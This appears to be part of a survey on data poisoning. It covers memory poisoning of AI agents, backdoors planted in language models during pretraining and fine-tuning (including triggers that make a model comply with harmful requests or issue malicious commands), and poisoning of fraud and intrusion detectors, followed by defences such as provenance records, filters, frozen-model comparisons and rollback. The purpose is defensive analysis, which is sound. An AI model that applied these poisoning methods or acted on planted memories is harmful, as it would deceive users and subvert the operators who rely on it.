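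Attacks also became less successful over time with four of the five systems, in runs of up to 60 sessions without the earlier conversations. With Letta, the fifth, the attack success rate stayed at about 15%, probably because Letta supplies a core set of notes in every session. The rate fell to zero when Letta's memory already contained a long harmless history, so the same design can keep an attack out as well as preserve one.

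An agent that acts on a malicious memory may record what it did, which creates a second memory supporting the first. With the refined attack, between 37% and 63% of the sessions that retrieved malicious text retrieved at least one of these later entries. Deleting the original entry would therefore not be enough to undo the damage. An operator would have to trace what the agent wrote afterwards or restore the whole memory from before the attack, which would also erase legitimate notes made since then.

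More cautious memory systems might reduce the problem but would be less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), by Dash, Ge and colleagues, found that agents that save and retrieve memories more freely perform better on long tasks but are more exposed to poisoning. The paper also found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

Companies have already attempted memory poisoning outside research laboratories, on ordinary AI assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft reported more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, hidden behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. The prompts were instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The count doesn't show how many assistants saved the instructions or acted on them.

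### One batch or many updates

None of these experiments shows poison accumulating over many production updates. Karlsen and Eilertsen fine-tuned each model once on a single poisoned dataset. Hillel and colleagues varied the number of bad ratings but added them all in one round of training. *MemoryDojo* tests an agent over many memory updates, but the attacker acts only once, and Yang and colleagues leave repeated poisoning for future work. *REFINE* is designed to rebuild its guide repeatedly, but its main tests cover one rebuild at a time, with no attacker.

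Some research on agent memory comes closer to gradual poisoning. *MemoryGraft* (2025) describes a "gradual but consistent shift" in an agent that imitates false records of past work, for example by skipping checks. The attacker plants all the records at the start, so only the change in behaviour is gradual. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) discusses an earlier attack that needed the agent to save the same text hundreds of times. A simple check for duplicates would prevent this, so a patient attacker would have to vary the entries. *DriftGuard* (2026) mentions an attack of this type, MemCollusion, which combines individually harmless fragments.

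A triage agent could be vulnerable to a text-based version of the attack on the water plant. For example, it might close an alert about an administrator's tool on one server and save the verdict as a precedent. If the attacker then uses the tool on a slightly more sensitive server, the agent could find the precedent, close that alert too, and save a new precedent. Yang and colleagues suggest that several malicious memories can make an instruction look like established practice, but they did not test a sequence of small steps.

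The outcome for models that learn from ratings would depend on how the developer updates them. An attacker who cast two misleading votes a week would have cast about 100 after a year, the number that shifted the answers about financial news. If the developer retrained the original model on all the ratings collected to date, the last update would include all 100 votes and should resemble the single-batch experiment. If the developer instead trained the latest model on only the newest ratings, each update would include just two of the votes. Later training might erase their effect, or each update might leave a small change that the next one added to.

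## How much corruption is needed

The amount of corrupted data an attacker needs depends on the attacker's goal and on how much honest data affects the same decision. A hundred misleading votes changed a chatbot's answers about financial news, but an attacker would have to supply at least 5.5% of a small web server's traffic to get the easiest exploit past Kloft and Laskov's detector. Researchers also measure the amount in different units, so two figures that look far apart can describe the same attack.

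### Share, count and duration

Suppose an attacker adds 100 records a day for a month to a stream of 10,000 records a day. That is 1% of the stream, or 3,000 records in total. If the detector trains only on the latest week, the attacker supplies 1% of its training data. If it trains on the past month plus the two years of clean records before it, the same 3,000 records make up only 0.04%.

Some studies report corruption as a percentage of one class rather than of the whole dataset. *Robust IoT security using isolation forest and one class SVM algorithms* relabelled 30% of the attack samples in its training data as normal. The relabelled samples would be 0.6% of all records if attacks made up 2% of the data, but 15% if attacks made up half.

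Researchers can also test far more corruption than an attacker needs. *FortiNIDS*, a study of intrusion detection for smart cities, corrupted half of the training samples. It describes this as a worst-case stress test that may exceed typical levels in practice. The damage at 50% does not show whether corrupting 5% would have been enough.

The amount of corruption needed also depends on the attacker's goal. To make a detector fail generally, an attacker has to distort its decisions on many kinds of input. Getting one event through requires changing its decisions only on similar inputs, and a backdoor requires only that the model learn a pattern that other inputs lack. An attacker who can pick which records to corrupt may also need fewer of them. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Gallagher and colleagues in which swapping the "buy" and "sell" labels on the least profitable 10%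 of samples increased the losses of models that predict financial prices by more than 130%, a result that reflects the choice of samples as well as their number.

Gradual poisoning is naturally measured by how long it lasts, but the damage need not grow steadily with time. In a 2024 experiment by Zhan and colleagues, which the same survey summarises, an attacker added a few malicious records in each round of retraining. The model's error rate was zero after the first round, 0.21% after the fifth, 0.73% after the tenth and 30% after the fifteenth. An operator who extended the trend from rounds five to ten would have expected an error rate of little more than 1% at round fifteen. The data was artificial and had only two features. The jump may have happened because the decision boundary first moved through nearly empty space and then reached a dense group of points.

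### A small share overall, a large share locally

Suppose a bank's training data contains 300,000 payments, and 60 of them are frauds that the bank has recorded as genuine. These frauds make up 0.02% of the data, about the same share as in the simulated bank attacks. If they are spread over 30 accounts that each have eight genuine payments, they make up 20% of the 300 payments in those accounts.

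The 20% figure is the relevant one for stored profiles, because the bank computes each profile from one customer's payments. A shared model usually does not learn a separate rule for each account, so the effect of the frauds depends on how many similar honest payments all the bank's customers make. Thousands of honest payments may outweigh frauds that look like ordinary transfers, but there may be few similar payments to outweigh unusual ones.

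Suppose a simple classifier sorts payments into groups, as a decision tree does, and scores each group by the share of its past payments that were recorded as fraudulent. One group contains 100 past payments, including 20 known frauds, so its score is 20%. The bank flags scores above 10%. If another 100 payments in this group are recorded as genuine, the score falls to 10% and the bank stops flagging the group. The number of payments in other groups does not affect this score.

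Now suppose the bank grows tenfold and the group grows with it, to 1,000 payments and 200 frauds. The same change would take 1,000 extra payments, so the attacker needs a fixed share of the training data. But if hardly any honest customer uses the combination of features that defines the group, the bank's growth adds almost nothing to it, and the attacker needs a fixed number of payments. A rule stated only as a percentage of all training data, or only as a count, will therefore be wrong in one of these cases.

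### Five per cent of insurance labels

Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, trained a random forest to detect fraud using data from a set of one million insurance claims. Flipping 5% of the labels reduced recall, the share of frauds caught, from 88% to 47%. Zeng and colleagues also report these figures.

| Measure | Clean labels | Poisoned labels |
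|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 88% | 47% |
| Alerts that were correct | 79% | 38% |
| Honest claims flagged | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 97.2% | 74.5% |

The paper gives margins of error and mentions repeated runs, but omits the number of runs and the share of claims that were fraudulent. Readers can calculate that share from the results, but different rows give different answers. For the clean model, the first three rows imply that about 2% of claims were fraudulent, while the detection rate, false positive rate and accuracy together imply about 20%. For the poisoned model, the same two calculations give 3.5% and 45%. With 2% fraud, a model that caught 47% of frauds and flagged 2.8% of honest claims would be about 96% accurate. At least one of the published figures must therefore be wrong or come from different data.

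The size of the attack is also unclear. In one place the paper describes flipping 5% of the fraud labels, and in another 5% of both the fraud and non-fraud labels. If 2% of the million claims were fraudulent, the first version would change 1,000 labels. The second would change 50,000 and mark 49,000 honest claims as fraud, more than twice the 19,000 fraudulent claims still labelled correctly.

The second version better fits the paper's remark that the flips significantly altered the balance between the classes. It would also explain much of the damage, but it assumes an attacker who can edit the insurer's database. A fraudster who submits claims and hopes some go undetected could not cause these flips.

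The paper also lists the poisoning step before the split into training and test data. If Kure and colleagues flipped test labels as well, even a perfect detector would appear to catch only 28% of the frauds, because most of the claims marked as fraud would be honest. The study supports the claim that wrong labels can harm a fraud detector, but 5% is not a usable estimate of how many wrong labels it takes.

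### Two hundred and fifty documents

The best evidence for a fixed count comes from language models. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. It reports the largest experiment on poisoning during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, inserting 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

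Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed, but attacks with 250 worked at every model size tested. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attacker had needed to poison a fixed share of the text, the largest models would have been much harder to poison.

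The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the ordinary training data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The added examples were harmless requests without the trigger, so they did not teach the model how to respond to a harmful request that contained it. Similarly, the million payments in other groups leave the targeted group's score unchanged.

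Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more poisoned examples in total when the small batches a model learns from were densely packed with poison. They suggest that a model may need a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, in which case concentrating the poison in a few updates would waste some of it. But further training on clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors, so an attacker who spreads poison thinly could lose earlier gains between updates. The study did not test which effect would dominate over months of retraining.

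The number of documents is an imperfect measure of corruption. In its account of the study, Anthropic argues that attackers are limited mainly by whether they can get material into the training data, since someone guaranteed to get one web page included could always make that page longer. The study's 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens.

The study left open whether the count would hold for more complex behaviour and whether a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a language model into a product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both in a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a malicious command.

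When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the largest model (four billion parameters) issued the command on 92.7% of test prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. The researchers counted a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt could be much lower. Wording the poisoned documents differently, with the same share of poison, reduced the 92.7% to 3.2%.

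The researchers then tried smaller amounts of poison with the less effective trigger. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts. That result came from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison gave only 0.8%, so chance had a large influence at these levels. The 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that produced a dependable backdoor in the earlier study, but this backdoor was barely measurable. The earlier study's finding that the number of poisoned documents needed was nearly constant across model sizes was specific to a simple behaviour.

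### Why the count does not carry over to fraud scores

The low number is already cited outside its original setting. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) describes as an enterprise security issue the finding that "fewer than 300 poisoned files" can mislead a language model. The finding matters to companies that use such models, but it does not mean that 250 poisoned payments would put a backdoor in a bank's fraud detector.

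An attacker who writes a poisoned document chooses both the trigger and the response the model should learn, whereas a fraudster controls only some details of a payment and not its label. The trigger phrase also hardly ever occurs in clean text, so nothing there counteracts the poisoned documents. The details a fraudster can choose, such as the amount and time of day, also occur in the payments of honest customers and other thieves, and those payments continue to influence the detector's score.

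Many fraud classifiers are also far smaller than language models, and some of their training methods ignore patterns that occur in only a handful of records. A language model with billions of parameters can learn a response to a rare phrase with little change to its other behavior. A bank that rebuilds its classifier on a moving window of recent data discards old poisoned records, whereas a language model keeps what it learned in pretraining unless later training weakens it.

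Malware classifiers are a closer comparison, but even there the number of poisoned files is hard to interpret, because on Bodmas the altered malware evaded detection at least as often without the 100 poisoned files.

A large volume of clean data gives little protection if hardly any of it resembles the targeted events. A bank with a billion payments may have only a few hundred that resemble a new type of fraud.

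### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data even though it reduces the poisoned share, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*. The full paper, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), describes one of the experiments in detail. A language model told to answer in German generated lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained only on a few thousand of these lists continued to answer in English. When the researchers added ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the second model began to answer in German if the prompt contained the name Michael.

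The paper's explanation uses a simple regression model. If every training example contains the name, the data don't show whether an unusual feature of the lists goes with the name or with the task of continuing lists, and training tends to link the feature to the task. The clean examples involve the same task without the name, so training on them as well links the feature to the name instead.

In a second test, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating at programming tasks under an instruction that encouraged cheating. Training on these examples alone left the rate of misaligned answers at about 7%, similar to the untrained model's. When the researchers cut the poisoned examples to 20% of the data, the rate under the same instruction rose to 16%.

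These experiments used small models and specially constructed datasets, and the effect requires a trigger that the clean data lacks, so they do not show that clean data generally makes detectors less safe. But an operator who tests a suspicious batch of records by training on it alone could find no effect, then create a backdoor by mixing the batch with the rest of the data.

### Poison that keeps arriving

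Experiments with one batch of poison cannot show whether a model recovers when attacks continue. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* addresses this question for models that learn from a sequence of datasets, called tasks, each of which could be one week of network traffic. It covers methods that fit each new task while penalising large changes from the previous model.

The paper classifies attacks by how they grow with the total number of tasks, T:

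- An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to T, and infrequent if it never exceeds some fixed number.
- It is unbounded if the permitted strength of each attack grows at least in proportion to T, and bounded if it grows more slowly or stays the same.
- It is shifted if the changes push the data in some direction on average, and non-shifted if they average out to zero.

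Recovery here means that the model's excess error, compared with the best possible model, shrinks to zero as tasks accumulate.

| Frequency | Strength | Direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee of recovery |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee of recovery |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Recovery guaranteed with a suitable defence |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Recovery guaranteed with a suitable defence |

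Gradual poisoning usually belongs in the first row because its small steps keep pushing in the same direction. Making each step smaller therefore does not restore the guarantee. As with the ageing sensor and the patient intruder, the data alone is not enough to distinguish a malicious shift from a real change. Random corruption of the same strength is less dangerous because its effects tend to cancel out.

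The theorem proves only that in some cases no method of this type can guarantee recovery, and it assumes an attacker who knows the current model and data. Many attacks in the table's first row could still fail. A permanent error can also be small, as when an attacker supplies 5% of the traffic to Kloft and Laskov's detector.

The definitions also don't give an operator a number to watch for. An attacker who corrupts one weekly update in 20 for as long as the system runs counts as frequent, while one who corrupts 50 updates in a row and then stops counts as infrequent. After a year, the second attacker would have corrupted far more updates. The theory describes what happens in the long run, and a bank may lose a lot of money before then.

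### One poisoned task

Poisoning a single task can cause lasting damage if the model has no access to earlier data. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) tested image classifiers that learn new categories in stages and keep no old images. The attacker could corrupt the images in one task, for example by blurring them, but left the labels correct and could not see the model or any other task.

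In one test, the classifier learned ten categories in five tasks of two categories each. The researchers corrupted every image in one of the third task's categories, which was 10% of all the training images. The model could then separate that task's two categories by the corruption instead of learning what the objects looked like. By the end of training, accuracy was 43.8% on the earlier tasks, compared with 62.3% without poisoning, and 50.2% on the later tasks, compared with 63.9%. When the researchers trained a model on all ten categories together, the same corruption did not reduce accuracy on the other tasks.

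The attack had to corrupt much of the data in the task it targeted. In a larger test with 100 categories, the researchers got a strong effect by corrupting every image in half of one task's categories, or 5% of all the data. Corrupting 80% of those images, or 4% of all the data, was much less effective. In the weaker attack, the model still saw some clean images from every category. That difference is more informative than the overall percentages, which on their own could suggest a threshold between 4% and 5%.

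Storing clean examples from earlier tasks also weakened the attack, because it made the training more like learning all the tasks at once. So a detector that a bank rebuilds from months of payments should be less vulnerable than one that only adjusts to the latest batch. Few outsiders could corrupt every example of a class in a bank's daily data. Corrupting a whole class is more plausible when the class is rare, such as a new malware family whose only known samples come from one source.

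These results are compatible with the theory's guarantee for infrequent attacks. The guarantee depends on a defence and a long sequence of later tasks, but the ten-category test ended two tasks after the poisoning. The tasks in the experiment also introduced different categories, so later training did not include clean examples of what the model had forgotten.

### The main studies compared

Each amount below worked or had a measurable effect in a particular test. Most are not minimums, and the rows are comparable only where the unit, the goal and the control over labels are similar.

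| Study and target | Goal | Unit | Amount | Control of labels | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kloft and Laskov: web anomaly detector | Pass one exploit | Share of incoming traffic | 5.5–15.2%, depending on the exploit | No labels; detector learns from what it accepts | Predicted shares at which exploits begin to pass |
| Rubinstein and colleagues: backbone network detector | Hide floods | Extra traffic on the attacked links for one week | 10% | No labels | Missed floods rose from 3.67% to 28% |
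| Kravchik and colleagues: water plant autoencoder | Hide one attack | Count of poisoned signal samples | 1–11 with short sequences | No labels; detector learns from what it accepts | All seven attacks hidden |
| Paladini and colleagues: bank fraud models | Steal from chosen accounts | Share of all payments | 0.011–0.024% without full knowledge | Indirect: missed frauds count as genuine | €41,995–388,342 stolen; contribution of poisoning unknown |
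| Kure and colleagues: insurance fraud model | General failure | Share of labels | 5%, described in two ways | Full | Frauds caught fell from 88% to 47%, but the figures conflict |
| Zhan and colleagues, in the survey by Zeng and colleagues: artificial data | Shift the decision boundary | Rounds of retraining | 15 | Not stated in the survey | Error rose from 0% to 30% |
| Nelson and colleagues: spam filter | General failure | Share of messages | 1% | None; labels correct | 36% of legitimate mail misclassified |
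| Severi and colleagues: malware classifier | Backdoor | Share of training files | 1%, or 6,000 files | None; labels correct | Under 3% of malware with the pattern caught when features could be set freely |
| Yang, Lie and Papernot: malware classifier on Bodmas | Backdoor | Count of inserted files | 100, or about 0.3% | None; labels correct | 87–100% of altered malware passed, compared with 96–100% before poisoning |
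| Karlsen and Eilertsen: alert-sorting language models | Dismiss one user's alerts | Count of fine-tuning examples | 100, or 9% | Full | All dismissed, but perhaps other users' alerts too |
| Hillel and colleagues: chatbot trained on ratings | Spread false financial news | Share of rated answers | 10% of 2,000 | Attacker's own votes | False choices rose from 34% to 81% |
| Souly and colleagues: language models in pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger | Count of documents | 250 | Attacker writes the whole text | Worked at all four model sizes; 100 documents failed |
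| Hu and colleagues: computer-operating agents | Malicious command after a trigger | Share of pretraining text | 0.1% | Attacker writes the whole text | Command on 10.5% or 92.7% of prompts within 32 attempts, depending on the trigger |
| Pawlak and colleagues: image classifier that learns in stages | General failure | Share of all training images | 10%, in one category of one task | None; labels correct | Accuracy on earlier tasks 43.8% instead of 62.3% |

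## Preventing, detecting and undoing gradual poisoning

An operator can keep corrupted records out of the training data, limit their effect during training, or find and undo the damage afterwards. A patient attacker who gets past one of these defences may still fail at another. For example, if a thief's payments look too ordinary for an outlier filter to catch, the operator still has a record of which accounts made them.

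### Recording where data came from

*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the fullest official advice. It recommends a database that records where each piece of data came from and how it has changed. Staff can add entries but not alter old ones, and anyone who revises the data signs the revision digitally. Before each training run, software checks the database's certificate and stops the run if the check fails. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend logging every filter and transformation so that investigators can tell which step let the poison in.

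These measures work against an intruder who edits stored labels, but they don't stop a fraudster who makes a payment through the normal channel. The record of that payment is authentic, and a signature can prove only that nobody has changed it since it arrived, not that the payment was honest.

Records of where training data came from become more useful after something has gone wrong. If, for each payment, a bank stores the account, device, label source and version of the model that approved it, an investigator who identifies one bad account can find everything that account added to the training data.

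### Limiting each source

Capping the number of records a detector learns from each source forces an attacker to control more sources. In Kloft and Laskov's web experiment, the easiest exploit required about 840 requests a day. If the detector learned from at most ten requests per internet address per day, the attacker would need about 84 addresses instead of one. The cap would also discard some requests from busy honest users, which would slightly raise the attacker's share of the training data.

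An attacker with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, can easily get 84 addresses. Bank accounts are harder to get, but an attack may need only a few payments from each. In the Milan simulation, thieves with limited knowledge of the detector got an average of only two to four frauds per victim past it over two months, so a cap would have to be very low to stop them.

For data collected from the web, the NSA guidance suggests a different limit, which is to trust an image and caption pair only if it appears on many websites. A bank could similarly wait until many unrelated customers show a new pattern before treating it as normal. This would stop an attacker with a few accounts, but the detector would take longer to learn about a new shop or an unusual, legitimate way of paying.

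### Waiting for uncertain labels

Much of the poison in a fraud detector's training data consists of frauds that nobody has reported yet. Suppose cardholders report half of the missed frauds within a week and 90% within 60 days. A bank that labels undisputed payments "genuine" after a week would mislabel half of the missed frauds, while waiting 60 days would reduce that to a tenth.

The delay doesn't help when nobody will ever complain, as when a fraudster owns the account and pays accomplices. It also keeps recent genuine payments out of the training data. The bank could add confirmed frauds immediately, but this would skew the newest data toward fraud. If a new online shop opened, the only payments to it in the training data might be fraudulent, and the model could learn to block payments to it. Investigators' verdicts would partly correct this, because some of them confirm that recent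 payments were genuine.

### Filtering outliers

The NSA guidance recommends removing suspicious records before every training run. This filtering works well against crude poison, such as extreme values or many copies of the same record, but it failed against the Milan thieves, who chose amounts and times to suit each victim.

Even a very accurate filter may not be enough if attackers can easily submit large amounts of poison. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate this with the finding that 250 documents, which they estimate at about 287,000 tokens, can plant a backdoor in a language model. If a filter catches 99.9% of the poison, the attacker can compensate by submitting a thousand times as much. That is 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens.

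The same arithmetic is more encouraging for a bank, because attackers can't add payments as easily as they can publish web pages. A filter that catches 90% of poisoned payments forces a thief to make ten times as many attempts to get the same number through, and each attempt needs a usable account and may expose it.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples to check that a filter still works. To test for gradual poisoning, the planted samples should include a slow series of small changes as well as single bad records, because a filter that catches every obvious outlier may still accept each change. Operators also have to keep the planted samples out of the final training data.

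The NSA guidance also suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned records, but this helps only if the clean records resemble the targeted events.

### Averages that resist extreme values

Many models learn by averaging the updates computed from individual records, so one extreme record can have a large effect. A robust average limits that effect, as the medians in ANTIDOTE did for network traffic. It is less effective against an attacker who avoids extreme values.

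Suppose honest values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker supplies 5% of the data. The table shows how far two attacks shift three kinds of average.

| Method | Attacker always submits 100 | Attacker always submits 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 5 | 0.005 |
| Median | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Average without the highest and lowest 10% | 0.089 | 0.006 |

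The median resists the crude attack much better than the ordinary average does, but it resists the subtle one much worse. It depends on how many values lie above it, not how far above, so a value of 0.1 shifts it as much as a value of 100. The trimmed average does reasonably well against both, and an attacker with 5% of the data cannot shift it by more than 0.089.

A small shift may still get one payment or web request past the detector. Robust methods can also discard the information a fraud detector most needs. A new type of fraud first appears as a few unusual records, which a trimmed average may exclude until there are many more.

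### Testing each new batch

An operator can reject a new batch of data if training on it makes the model noticeably worse on trusted cases. The SpamBayes experiment showed that this defence misses poison aimed at events unlike any of the trusted cases.

Gradual poisoning can also get past a limit on each batch. Suppose a bank rejects any batch that lowers the share of frauds caught by more than half a percentage point. If each weekly batch lowers the share by 0.1 points, the bank accepts them all, and the share falls by 2.6 points in 26 weeks. The bank can prevent this by also limiting the total drop since the last trusted version of the detector.

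### Models trained on separate partitions

A bank can split its training data into separate parts, train a model on each, and have the models vote. Each poisoned record then affects only one model. If 80 of 101 models vote "fraud" on a payment and 21 vote "genuine", an attacker must change at least 30 votes to reverse the result. Poisoning 29 or fewer parts therefore cannot reverse it, whatever the poisoned records contain. This guarantee assumes that the poison has not also changed the labels or stored profiles that the other models use.

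How the bank splits the data affects whether the guarantee holds. In the earlier example, 300,000 payments included 60 missed frauds spread over 30 accounts. If the bank assigned payments to parts at random, the frauds would land in about 45 of the 101 parts, too many for the guarantee to hold. If it kept each customer's payments together, they would land in about 26, few enough for it to hold. An attacker could still change the vote's result by using more accounts or by choosing payments on which the vote was already close.

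The main drawback is that each model has very little fraud to train on. The Italian bank in the Milan studies listed 606 frauds against 96 customers. If it split these frauds by customer among 101 models, about 39 models would have none. Using fewer, larger parts would give each model more examples but weaken the guarantee.

The NSA guidance recommends combining several models because poison may affect only some of them. But a single poisoned record can reach most of the decision trees in a typical random forest, because each tree trains on a random sample of the same data and about 63% of these samples include any given record.

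### A guarantee against an attacker who adapts

Partitioning puts a bound on how many poisoned records it takes to change a decision. Bose and colleagues instead bound the long-run damage that an attacker can do by watching every update and adapting. Earlier guarantees covered attackers who chose all their poison in advance.

In this setting, the model updates after every record. Each record comes from the attacker with a fixed probability ε, and otherwise from honest data whose distribution never changes. The attacker knows the whole history and can choose any record from a fixed permitted set. The attacker tries to maximize the model's average loss, a measure of its errors, over time.

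The proof assigns a number, λ, to every possible state of the model. Whatever the choice of λ, the following holds:

long-run average loss ≤ the largest possible value of [current loss + expected λ after the next update − current λ]

The maximum is taken over every state of the model and every permitted malicious record. If λ stays bounded, its changes cancel out over a long period, so the average of the bracketed expression equals the average loss. That average can't exceed the maximum, which already allows for the attacker's best choice in every state. Some choices of λ give upper limits on the loss that are too high to be useful, so the researchers use optimization to find a good λ.

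A running average shows how this works. Suppose the average, a, moves a fraction η of the way towards each record, honest records average zero, and the attacker can submit any value z between −1 and 1. Use a itself as the loss and set λ = a/η. The expected average after the next record is (1 − η)a + ηεz, so the bracketed expression becomes

a + [(1 − η)a + ηεz]/η − a/η = εz

This is never more than ε. An attacker with 5% of the records therefore can't hold the average above 0.05 in the long run, however they time their records. An attacker who always submits 1 reaches the same limit, so watching the model gives the attacker no advantage in this simple case. Kloft and Laskov's limit for the same share was slightly higher, 0.053 radii, because their permitted region moved with the average.

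Bose and colleagues tested the method on linear classifiers, which base decisions on a weighted sum of features. In one task, the classifier had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. The researchers corrupted between 1% and 5% of the data and tried three standard attacks. The loss under the most damaging attack always stayed below the calculated limit.

The paper graphs these limits but doesn't list their values. For a classifier, the limit has to be below 1 to guarantee anything about the error rate. The loss function gives at least 1 for every mistake, so a limit of 0.3, for example, would guarantee an error rate of no more than 30%.

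In tests on human ratings of chatbot answers, poorly chosen training settings produced higher limits and more damage under attack. An operator could therefore use the method to choose safer settings before any attack.

The results for estimating an average are harder to interpret. Bose and colleagues report that adding random noise to each update greatly reduced the error under attack, but in theory it should increase the error. The noise averages zero, so it does not pull the estimate back, but it does make the estimate more scattered, which increases the loss, measured as squared error. An attacker who always responded optimally should do at least as well with the noise as without it.

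The guarantee is also hard to apply to a working fraud detector. It assumes that honest data never drifts, but detectors are retrained because it does. The classification tests measured average loss on all normal data, so a low limit on that average would not protect a particular customer. The researchers left deep neural networks for future work, and their method for linear classifiers doesn't cover the random forests and boosted trees in the Milan studies.

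### Comparing each model with a frozen one

The operator can compare each new model with a fixed earlier version, because comparing it only with last week's version can hide a slow decline. Both models score the same protected test set, which staff have checked carefully and kept out of the update loop.

Suppose the test set contains 1,000 frauds. The frozen model catches 900, and poisoning makes each weekly model catch an average of one fewer than the previous week's. Each new model's count also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of three. The expected drop between consecutive weeks is then one fraud, but the difference has a standard deviation of about four, so a weekly comparison can't reliably distinguish the poisoning from chance. After 26 weeks, the expected drop from the frozen model's result is 26, far more than chance would explain.

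The NSA guidance says that slow changes are more likely to be data drift, while abrupt changes are more likely to come from an attacker. This may be right about most slow changes, but an operator who investigated only abrupt ones would miss gradual poisoning. The guidance also recommends continuous monitoring, which would catch more gradual poisoning if it included comparisons over months.

As the test set ages, staff should add newly verified cases but keep the old ones, and report results for each period separately. Otherwise a model could get worse on older types of fraud while the overall score stayed the same.

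A backdoor or an attack on a few customers may not affect any case in the test set, so the operator can also run the frozen and new models on current traffic and look for payments that only the frozen model flags. This gives analysts a much smaller group of payments to examine, but it doesn't prove an attack, because many of the differences will come from useful learning, such as recognising a popular new shop.

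### Why random audits find so little

If 0.02% of accepted payments are poison, checking n of them at random has a probability of 1 − 0.9998ⁿ of finding at least one poison payment. Checking 1,000 gives an 18% chance, and a 95% chance requires checking about 15,000. That would take about 150 days at 100 checks a day, the number of cards that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed investigators could handle.

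The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every poisoned payment they see. If they recognise only half, they need to check about 30,000 payments. An audit that finds one poisoned payment still leaves most of the others in place. In the example with 60 missed frauds among 300,000 payments, 15,000 checks would find only three on average.

Choosing which payments to check helps far more than checking more of them. If the frozen and new models disagree on 500 payments and 30 of these are frauds, checking those payments would find about one fraud for every 17 checked. If the bank already suspects the 30 affected accounts, and a fifth of their payments are frauds, checking those accounts' payments would find about one for every five.

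| Payments that staff check | Share that are poison | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted payments | 0.02% | about 15,000 |
| Payments that only the frozen model flags | 6% | 49 |
| Payments from suspected accounts | 20% | 14 |

Random checks are still worth doing on a small scale, because an attacker who knows which payments the bank targets can avoid the targeted checks. Random checks also let the bank estimate how many errors the targeted checks miss. But a clean random sample of 1,000 payments is weak evidence that the data contains no poison.

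### Restoring a clean version

To undo the damage, the operator needs a version of the detector saved before the attack began. If the poisoning lasted eight weeks and the bank keeps only the last four weekly versions, it has no clean version to restore. Banerjee and Aarne warn that saving full details of every training step would create major storage problems for the largest AI models. A typical fraud classifier is much smaller, so a bank should be able to keep every version it has released.

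Each snapshot should include the training data, the customers' stored profiles and the alert threshold, since poisoning may have changed all of them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing each saved model cryptographically to reveal later tampering, but, as with stored payments, the signature doesn't show that the data was clean.

Kloft and Laskov's rule of halting updates when false alarms rise is an automatic form of rollback, but it may not detect a small, targeted shift. A manual rollback might work as follows:

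1. Stop updates and restore the last version that staff believe is clean.
2. Use the records of origin to find everything the suspected accounts or devices contributed.
3. Correct the labels or remove the records, and recompute the affected profiles.
4. Use the restored model to score payments made since the attack began, and investigate those it flags but the poisoned model accepted.
5. Train a new model on the corrected data and compare it with the restored one before release.

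The fourth step matters because the poisoned model may have let through other criminals' frauds, which the bank may also have stored as genuine. Correcting a fraud's label is usually better than deleting the record, because the next model can learn from the corrected record.

If staff can't tell which payments were fraudulent, they can delete all payments from the affected accounts and lose little honest data. In the example with 30 affected accounts, this would remove 240 honest records and the 60 frauds, together 0.1% of the training data. Deleting everything from the past eight weeks would do much more harm, because the model would lose recent examples of both honest behaviour and fraud.

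### The cost of learning more slowly

Longer delays, stricter filters and less frequent updates give staff more time to notice poisoning. They also make the detector slower to adapt when honest behaviour or criminal methods change.

With Kloft and Laskov's running average, this drawback can be large. Suppose honest web traffic drifts by 0.1 radii every 100,000 requests, about a week's traffic at the institute they studied. With a window of 1,000 requests, the centre eventually trails the honest average by about 0.001 radii. With a window of 100,000, it trails by about 0.1. The longer window makes an attacker who controls 5% of the traffic a hundred times slower, but with either window that attacker can't hold the centre more than a mean of 0.053 radii from the honest average. With the longer window, ordinary drift would therefore cause a larger error than the attack.

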